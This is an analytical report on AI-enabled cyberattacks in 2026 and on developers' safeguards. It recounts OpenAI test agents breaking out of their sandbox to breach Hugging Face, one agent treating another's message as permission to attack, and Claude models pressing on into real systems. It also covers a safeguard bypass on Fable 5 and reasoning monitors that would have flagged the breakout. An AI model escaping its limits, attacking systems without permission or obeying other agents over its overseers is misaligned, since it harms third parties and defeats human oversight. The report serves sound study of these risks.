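On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end" by that system. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

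OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's systems to get both, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

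The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This suggests that the agents turned to outside systems largely because they would not give up on tasks they could not solve. The attack gained them nothing. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found those answers.

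On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them with the other agents. From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained more login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

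OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise what the messages meant. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way out.

The weaknesses Bengio and colleagues had described did not stop this attack. The agents recovered from setbacks and used messages to continue where others had left off. They were still disorganised and sometimes blocked each other's work, and the agents most responsible used an extremely large amount of computation. The incident shows that a large group of agents can carry out a long attack, but it is weaker evidence about what a single agent can do reliably.

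In the espionage campaign, a person decided when to attack. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated that message as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part.

The evidence for this incident is much stronger than for the 2025 campaign. The victim and the developer both published accounts, the security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the attacker used familiar methods, and that only its speed and autonomy were new.

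### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude entered real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude to attack a fictional target and said that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, so it reached real systems without breaking out of a sealed environment. Because of what Anthropic had told it, Claude took most of the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.

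The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued. It took login details and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of company data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
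- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The model that stopped was the newest, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot show that newer models behave better. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair where Claude had been misled about its surroundings, but less fair for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real.

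The earliest incident dates from April 2026, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that no autonomous attack has happened. Victims may miss an attack, or notice it without realising that AI carried it out.

### Why an attack nobody ordered differs from misuse

In a misuse case, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The developer can look for suspicious requests and close that person's account, and the police can look for a culprit. The staff running these tests had a legitimate purpose, so such measures would have found no malicious user. Preventing similar incidents depends more on securing test environments, monitoring what agents do, and training them to stop when a task is impossible or would take them outside its limits.

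OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not used it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the software on records of the incident, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

The incidents are still relevant to misuse because a criminal could direct the same abilities at a chosen victim. Most criminals would lack some of the advantages OpenAI's agents had, including reduced safeguards, large amounts of computing power and a starting point inside OpenAI's own network. But the agents were only trying to get answers to a test, and someone trying to cause damage could have done much more with the same access. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities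 soon.

### Malicious campaigns in 2026

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack, which it named JadePuffer, as the first run entirely by an AI agent. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), the agent broke in, moved through the victim's systems and encrypted 1,342 items of data. It diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds, the kind of recovery agents had struggled with in 2025. But it never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

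ZeroFox notes that Sysdig confirmed a person had set up the attack, chosen the victim and provided the infrastructure. Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026) describes that person as apparently unskilled.

Whether JadePuffer was "fully autonomous" depends on whether choosing the victim counts as part of the attack. The answer may not matter much for how much harm AI could do. Choosing a victim can take minutes, and one person could give an agent a long list of targets, so an AI that handles everything afterwards removes most of the labour that limits attackers. JadePuffer is stronger evidence that an AI can do this than that it can do it well, because the attack was badly botched.

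In another 2026 campaign, a Chinese-speaking attacker used an AI agent to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. But the confirmed damage came from weaknesses the attacker exploited manually, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Judging a campaign by the share of work that AI did can therefore mislead, because the automated part may not be the part that succeeded.

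Anthropic also found that the method behind the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations automated much of its work, from preparing its software to stealing data. Its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the automation. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider.

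A group of Chinese-speaking attackers, two of them undergraduates, used AI agents to search for unknown software flaws around the clock. The group targeted about 50 organisations, but its members still took part directly in the intrusions.

People generally still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but they had handed some other decisions to AI agents. One Russian-speaking criminal let agents find weaknesses in live systems and exploit them without supervision. In the 2025 campaign, a person had to approve the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them.

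None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, so AI may now be able to automate more of an attack than these cases show. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were unusual, which makes them weak evidence of how common such automation is.

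## Trends in cyberattacks and the threat to critical infrastructure

Several kinds of cyberattack became more common in 2024 and 2025, and attackers used AI in many of them, but nobody has established how much of the increase AI caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names critical infrastructure as a possible target but describes no case in which attackers used AI to disrupt power, water or transport. The clearest case since then is a January 2026 attack on a Mexican water utility, in which the attackers tried and failed to reach the control systems.

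### Four trends and AI's part in them

Bengio and colleagues compiled a table of four kinds of malicious activity. For each, they give the trend, quote evidence that attackers were using AI, and judge how much AI contributed. Companies that sell security products, such as Microsoft, Zscaler and Dragos (which specialises in industrial systems), reported most of the trends. The World Economic Forum and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported the others.

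| Activity | Trend | Judgement of AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Microsoft saw 32% more identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. The World Economic Forum saw a sharp rise in phishing in 2024. | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | ODNI expected activity to continue and grow. The table describes it as sustained at a high level. | Likely contributed |
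| Data and credential theft | Zscaler found that ten major ransomware families stole 92.7% more data. Microsoft saw 23% more attempts to steal login details. Dragos counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Attack development | Microsoft found that attackers were quickly turning newly disclosed flaws into working attacks. | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

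Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over money or login details. AI can write such messages, and several companies had seen multiple groups use it in real operations. CrowdStrike, for example, found that attackers increasingly adopted generative AI during 2024, especially to deceive people. This is good evidence that AI contributed to the increase, but it doesn't show whether AI caused 2% of it or 80%. Microsoft wrote only that the rise "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI. Its 32% figure is also an imprecise measure of phishing, because attackers can break into accounts in other ways, such as guessing passwords.

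Influence operations are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Microsoft, OpenAI and the European Union's diplomatic service have all found AI-generated material in real campaigns. But the ODNI quotation in the table is a forecast, so the table doesn't show that these campaigns have increased. AI may have made them cheaper without making them more common.

The evidence on theft includes an attacker who relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software, and a ransomware gang that used a data-destroying program probably written by a language model. These cases show that criminals use AI, but a gang that could have bought or written similar software without it may only have saved time. Bengio and colleagues think some of the attackers would probably not have acted without AI. On attack development, they could not tell whether AI had enabled anyone to carry out a substantial attack beyond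 their own skill.

Every source for theft and attack development is a company, and the table's three non-company sources appear only under phishing and influence operations. Security companies' customers are not a random sample of possible victims, and alarming figures help these companies sell their products.

### Why more attacks do not show that AI caused them

Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% between 2023 and 2024, although the table's caption gives the period as 2024 to 2025. Dragos documented 1,693 of these attacks in 2024, which implies about 905 in 2023. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Microsoft also reported an 87% rise, but in ransomware and other destructive attacks generally.

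Dragos had reported the same percentage before. It counted 605 attacks in 2022, 87% more than in 2021, according to TechTarget's *Dragos*. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so chatbots can hardly explain that rise. Dragos pointed to political tensions, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and to "ransomware as a service", in which criminals supply ready-made ransomware to others.

The later figures do not clearly show growth accelerating as AI improved. The counts imply growth of about 50% in 2023 and 87% in 2024, and Dragos (2026) reported growth of 64% in 2025. The 87% rise is not by itself evidence that AI contributed, though AI could have contributed in any of these years, perhaps while another cause weakened.

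Dragos also reported, in its announcement of the 2024 figures, that the number of ransomware groups targeting industrial organisations had risen from 50 to 80 (60%). Attacks per group therefore rose by only about 17% (1.87 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.17). AI may have helped some new groups get started, but ransomware as a service may have too, and some "new" groups are old ones under new names. In the announcement, Dragos emphasised geopolitical conflict and poorly secured remote access, and did not name AI as a cause.

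Better detection could also raise the count. Suppose 2,000 attacks happened in each of two years, and a company recorded 45% of them in the first year and 84% in the second. Its count would rise by 87%, from 900 to 1,680. Detection probably did not improve that much in one year, but a smaller improvement could still account for part of the rise. Dragos' *Launched* suggests that detection could still improve a lot, because many organisations wrongly record attacks on industrial systems as ordinary office incidents. The true number of attacks is therefore probably far higher than the recorded one.

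The published counts are also hard to reconcile. Dragos said that ransomware groups attacked an average of 34 industrial organisations a week in the first half of 2024 and more than twice as many in the second half. That would come to more than 2,600 organisations over the year, compared with the 1,693 attacks it documented. The two figures may count different things, but this is unclear from the announcement.

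To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know which attacks involved AI and how many of those would have happened without it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked for data on the much narrower question of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found no public source with complete figures for any year. Its definition covers any use of AI in support of an attack, so even a complete count would include a criminal who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note. Researchers also cannot randomly give some criminals access to AI and withhold it from others, as uplift studies do with volunteers.

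### Criminal markets for AI tools

Ready-made AI tools sold on underground markets could increase the number of attackers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which cites Anthropic and Google on this trade, says sellers also offer AI-generated ransomware. It gives no figures for sales or for attacks carried out with these products.

This trade extends the older one in ransomware as a service, which Dragos already thought in 2022 was making it easier for newcomers to become attackers. Buyers of finished ransomware may not care whether a person or a model wrote it, so AI may help sellers more than buyers, by letting sellers produce and update their products faster.

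Some malicious software also contacts an AI model while it runs. At the end of 2025, this technique was still experimental and fairly easy to disrupt. Models were too large to build into the software, so attackers relied on outside AI services, which could close their accounts.

### How industrial systems differ from office systems

Of the figures in the table, the Dragos figure is the most closely related to critical infrastructure, but it is not evidence about AI. A chart elsewhere in the report shows how confident 409 survey respondents in 57 countries were in preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it does not measure the attacks themselves.

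Office computers mainly handle information, while operational technology controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators, often through small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. An office system failure may leave staff without access to their files, but a failure in operational technology may cut off a town's water supply or leave equipment running in a dangerous state.

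Attackers can cause this kind of disruption by locking the servers that run the control software, which can leave operators unable to monitor or control equipment that still works. Of the industrial ransomware cases Dragos responded to in 2024, 75% led to a partial shutdown of operational technology and 25% to a full one.

Installing a software update, or patch, can mean stopping the process that the software controls, so an operator may have to wait for planned maintenance. About a quarter of the security advisories Dragos reviewed in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. Operators also may not know that a controller is exposed to the internet if an outside supplier connected it.

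Patching industrial systems slowly is often reasonable, because many of their flaws give an attacker no useful way to affect the physical process. Dragos judged that only 2 or 3% of the flaws it reviewed in 2025 needed immediate attention. But waiting becomes riskier if AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks that use it.

Operators have similar reasons to be careful with AI defences. An automated response to a false alarm might lock an office worker out of their email for an hour, but at a water plant it could stop the pumps. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI security tools. Many operators also lack the data these tools would need. Only 46% of Dragos's assessments found adequate monitoring of industrial networks.

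### Confirmed and suspected uses of AI against infrastructure

Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly sped up or scaled existing cyberattacks by 2025, based partly on that year's threat assessment by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They also cited a 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as evidence that AI can help at several stages of an attack. Both assessments predate the incidents of 2026.

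The best-documented incident is an attack on a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. It was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items related to the utility, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the collected data.

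The attacker broke into the utility's office network and asked Claude to explore it. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to target industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude recognised on its own that one system was connected to the utility's operations, judged it an important target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

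This is strong evidence that AI can supply some of the specialist knowledge an attacker lacks, but much weaker evidence that it can cause physical damage, because recognising an industrial system is only an early step in attacking it. Dragos found no new industrial attack methods, and it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any of its real-world investigations. The company reported these limits even though it sells industrial security products, recommends more of the monitoring it provides, and so had a commercial reason to exaggerate what AI could do.

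In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used type of industrial controller. In their advisory, the agencies called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They said that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such scripts.

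The U.S. agencies did not identify the attackers, who seemed to be studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory therefore confirms that attackers used AI against infrastructure, but not that AI helped them cause damage.

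Actual disruption happened around the same time, but AI's role in it is uncertain. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers. Attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the device named in the federal warning played a key role in these attacks. This makes AI involvement plausible, but targeting the same kind of device does not prove that the attackers used the same scripts.

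The Telegraph also reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. An industrial security specialist expressed medium confidence to Sabin that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown in late August, and Sabin's account does not establish that the attackers used AI at the plant.

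Skilled groups have also attacked infrastructure without any known help from AI. In December 2025, a group that Dragos links to the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 attacked heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland. Dragos called it the first major coordinated attack on small, distributed energy sources such as wind and solar farms, and did not mention AI in its account. In January 2024, another attack cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine during freezing weather. Any effect of AI may come mainly from helping less experienced attackers attempt what groups like these can already do.

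By December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued a guide to defending against attackers who use AI frameworks to find flaws and break into networks quickly. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) reports that incidents had affected government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. These incidents are further evidence of a real problem, but an organisation can suffer a break-in without losing control of physical equipment.

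### Preparing for safeguards to fail

The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses strengthening society's defences as an extra layer of protection, because safeguards on AI models may fail and some risks are beyond any developer's control. It defines "resilience" as the ability to resist harm, keep functioning during it, recover and adapt.

A water utility could start protecting itself from cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login and regularly checking its systems for flaws. If attackers still get in, separate networks let the utility isolate the infected systems while backup equipment keeps essential services running. Offline copies of its data help it rebuild without paying a ransom. Reporting the attack to a qualified body helps other utilities prepare.

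The value of these measures does not depend on how many attacks AI has caused. A working backup, for example, is just as useful against ransomware whether a person or AI wrote it.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms, but the evidence from ordinary ransomware is encouraging. TechTarget, reporting on Dragos's findings, said that victims who strictly separated their office and industrial networks and tested offline backups recovered much faster in 2024 and avoided paying ransoms. In 2025, Dragos found that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained industrial ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry.

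These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of any one measure, because organisations that test their backups or monitor their networks well are likely to be better prepared in other ways. Still, the Mexican case shows that a fairly basic barrier can stop an AI-assisted attacker. Many organisations lack such a barrier, since Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. Dragos also expects prevention alone to become less effective as models improve, so operators need to be able to detect attackers who get through.

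An infrastructure operator's own preparations may not be enough if it depends on other operators. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work and flights remained disrupted. A power company with good backups could have the same problem if a cyberattack disabled the telephone network its repair crews use.

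Operators also have an incentive to spend too little on security. Suppose an attack would cost a water utility $1 million and the town it serves another $10 million. Protection that costs $2 million and would certainly prevent the attack is worth buying for the town as a whole, but the utility would spend more than it saved. Governments can narrow this gap with grants and tax credits, or by making operators pay for more of the harm.

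Public funding for protecting societal systems has been modest compared with spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities under President Biden, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones, with federal support for both. Treating them differently makes sense because a large utility may have staff who can act on a federal warning, while a small one may need someone to come and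 make the changes.

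## Safeguards against cyber misuse and access for defenders

In 2025, developers mostly tried to spot attackers among their users. As models became better at hacking in 2026, companies and the US government also began to restrict who could use the strongest ones. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access. Those defenders have found thousands of flaws, but software maintainers have fixed only a small share. There is little evidence so far that any of these measures has reduced harm.

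### A request that a defender or an attacker could make

Suppose a software company announces that it has fixed a flaw in a program that runs websites. Someone gives a chatbot the announcement and asks it to write a test that shows whether a server still has the flaw. The request might come from a hospital's security team looking for servers it forgot to update, or from a criminal looking for hospitals that haven't updated theirs.

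A hospital testing its own server and a criminal attacking it can send a model the same request, word for word. The model usually cannot check who owns the server. Refusing may leave the hospital's server exposed, but helping would save the criminal time. Bengio and colleagues call this a dual-use dilemma and warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security.

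Preventing misuse is harder in cybersecurity than in biology because many more people have a legitimate reason to ask for help. Security teams routinely check systems for known flaws, whereas few people ever need help with a dangerous pathogen. A filter that blocked every request for help finding known flaws would probably block far more defenders than attackers.

### What developers did in 2025

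AI companies closed accounts they could link to known attackers, ideally before the accounts had sent any harmful requests. This partly avoids the dual-use problem, because a request that seems innocuous by itself is alarming when it comes from a known extortion gang. But it doesn't stop attackers the companies haven't identified, and someone who loses an account can try to open another.

Companies also used classifiers to recognise patterns of misuse, such as requests to generate malicious software. The classifiers can catch unknown attackers, but they work better for requests with few defensive uses than for requests like the server test. Published threat reports gave other companies examples of misuse to look for. Some developers limited certain products to vetted organisations.

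In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts only after the attackers had broken into several organisations. Developers cannot use this measure against attackers who use open-weight models, because those models can be run without an account.

### AI agents that find and repair flaws

Bengio and colleagues also cite AI agents that look for flaws so that developers can fix them before anyone exploits them. One such agent, Google's Big Sleep, found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, in time to fix it before release.

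Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent announced in October 2025, also writes repairs. By then it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. OpenAI announced its own agent, Aardvark, the same month. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of programs. Ten of the flaws it found in real open-source software received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

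The fixes are probably the best evidence that these agents are useful, because the maintainers of outside projects had to approve them. The 92% figure comes from OpenAI's own test and does not account for false alarms, which defenders must spend time checking.

Critical sectors are slow to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard quality check for them. This does not hold back attackers, who can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten as long as the failures use few resources and nobody notices them.

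### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine established arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might change each. Attackers can choose when to strike and need only one success. Defenders design the networks, can monitor them, and can run larger AI models than an attacker could hide on a victim's computer. Lohn found no single answer to which side AI would help more.

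Lohn observes that writing a patch has rarely been the main difficulty. Installing one often takes much longer, because an update can interrupt a service or break another program. AI that tests updates could therefore help defenders more than AI that writes them faster.

The balance may also depend on how thoroughly both sides search. Murphy and Stone summarise a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender repairs everything it finds:

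- If each side finds 10%, the attacker knows of about 9 unrepaired flaws (100 × 0.1 × 0.9).
- If each side finds 50%, the attacker knows of 25.
- If each side finds 90%, the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1.

On these assumptions, AI that lets both sides search almost exhaustively would favour defenders. Murphy and Stone object that many organisations do not install the repairs. If an organisation installs only half of them, the attacker has about 10 usable flaws when each side finds 10%, but about 50 when each side finds 90% (100 × 0.9 × 0.55). The same progress in AI that protects a careful organisation gives attackers about five times as many usable flaws in this one.

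Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, began two months after Microsoft released a fix. In the same year, the credit agency Equifax updated most of its systems within days of a warning but missed one old application, which attackers used to steal records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had not fully introduced the automated updates that an audit had recommended years earlier.

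Many organisations that are careless about security have avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that these organisations become worth attacking. Security patches also give attackers clues about the flaws they fix, and AI can help attackers exploit those flaws sooner. Each new patch can therefore increase the danger to anyone slow to install it.

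AI could also help these organisations directly. An automatic inventory might have found Equifax's forgotten application, and Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in network monitoring. But they worry that trailing-edge organisations lack the money and staff to adopt such tools. The survey is only a rough measure of the problem, because it asked about policies rather than how quickly businesses install updates. The argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, though, since one missed application was enough for the breach at Equifax.

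If a thorough search for vulnerabilities favours defenders, one proposal is to let them search with a capable model before it is widely available. This helps only to the extent that they can find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches before others get a similar model. Lohn adds that controlled access could leave some defenders with stronger tools than others.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this approach on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it generally. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic also offered credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

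The early discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, although the two searches may also have differed in effort.

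Fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had repaired 75. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The low number of repairs was partly because the company was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details.

Later figures, which count flaws of all severities that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, show that the backlog has grown. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

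| Date | Flaws reported | Known repairs | Share repaired | Not known to be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the number without a known repair tripled. Anthropic's models had also found almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked. Anthropic may have missed some repairs, since maintainers do not always announce them. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and the figures do not include how many have.

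Companies have fixed their own code much faster than open-source projects have. Customers using Claude Security, a product built on Anthropic's publicly available models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They did not have to report a flaw to someone else and wait for a repair. This suggests that open-source projects need more people to check and apply repairs at least as much as they need better models.

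Outside specialists have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it while withholding details. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is sensible because publishing them would help attackers, but it makes the totals hard to check.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the project's public records after about five months. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but others can check these comparisons against the same records.

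The ledger had received only two bulk updates, so delays may explain some of the mismatch. Delays less easily explain the difference in severity, and Anthropic's own May figures also show that Mythos Preview tended to overrate severity. People checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, on condition that they met security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The credits are for repairing flaws as well as finding them, which fits the evidence that repair is where delays occur.

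### Access for vetted defenders

OpenAI had a similar arrangement before Anthropic's was complete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) reported that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations to decide who could use models that might speed up their defensive work. Organisations without access to Mythos Preview had by then been asking Anthropic for it for two months.

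In October, Anthropic replaced its simpler system of exemptions with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each allows.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software and checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
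| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants must prove their identity, and those who want to carry out test attacks must also show evidence of their security work. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the highest level. Extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse.

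These checks give Anthropic information that the request in the hospital example lacks. A security team with a registered business and a record of authorised testing is much more likely to be asking about its own servers. The checks cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account, so Anthropic also requires security measures such as multi-factor authentication, plus background checks for Red Team Access.

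Vetted access helps less for the organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about. A water utility with no security staff is unlikely to apply, and approval would not give it staff to install the repairs. Individuals and small organisations can apply for Defense Access, which aims to decide within two days, so paperwork is probably not the main obstacle. Smaller organisations may benefit more when their software suppliers use the models and make updates easier to install.

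### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In its 22 May update on Glasswing, Anthropic acknowledged that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards and kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for trusted organisations.

Fable 5's safeguards sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. In the hospital example, the security team might still get a usable test, while an attacker would lose the strongest model's help. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model.

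On 12 June, the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 search for software flaws despite its safeguards. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic developed a new system to detect such attempts, and the model returned the next day.

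Anthropic called the weakness "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. If that was right, the suspension inconvenienced legitimate users for 19 days without hindering attackers much. But Amazon's discovery was a good reason to doubt the safeguards, because within three days of release they had failed to block a task they were supposed to block. It is unclear from the public evidence how much danger the failure created.

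OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, then released it publicly on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The delay was meant to allow safety evaluations, but it would have been too short for much defensive work, since maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. OpenAI complied but did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. Both companies asked for a more consistent system for approving releases.

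On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause is stronger evidence of concern than another warning would have been, because a company can lose customers by delaying a product. But the pause alone cannot stop similar abilities from spreading. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

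The timing of Kimi's release also suggests how long a head start for defenders may last. The model matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests and came out almost seven months after Glasswing began. Two days before the release, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

### Evidence that these measures reduced harm

Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, reports that the model helped a bank taking part in Glasswing to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This is the clearest reported example of harm prevented, though the bank's other checks might have caught the transfer anyway.

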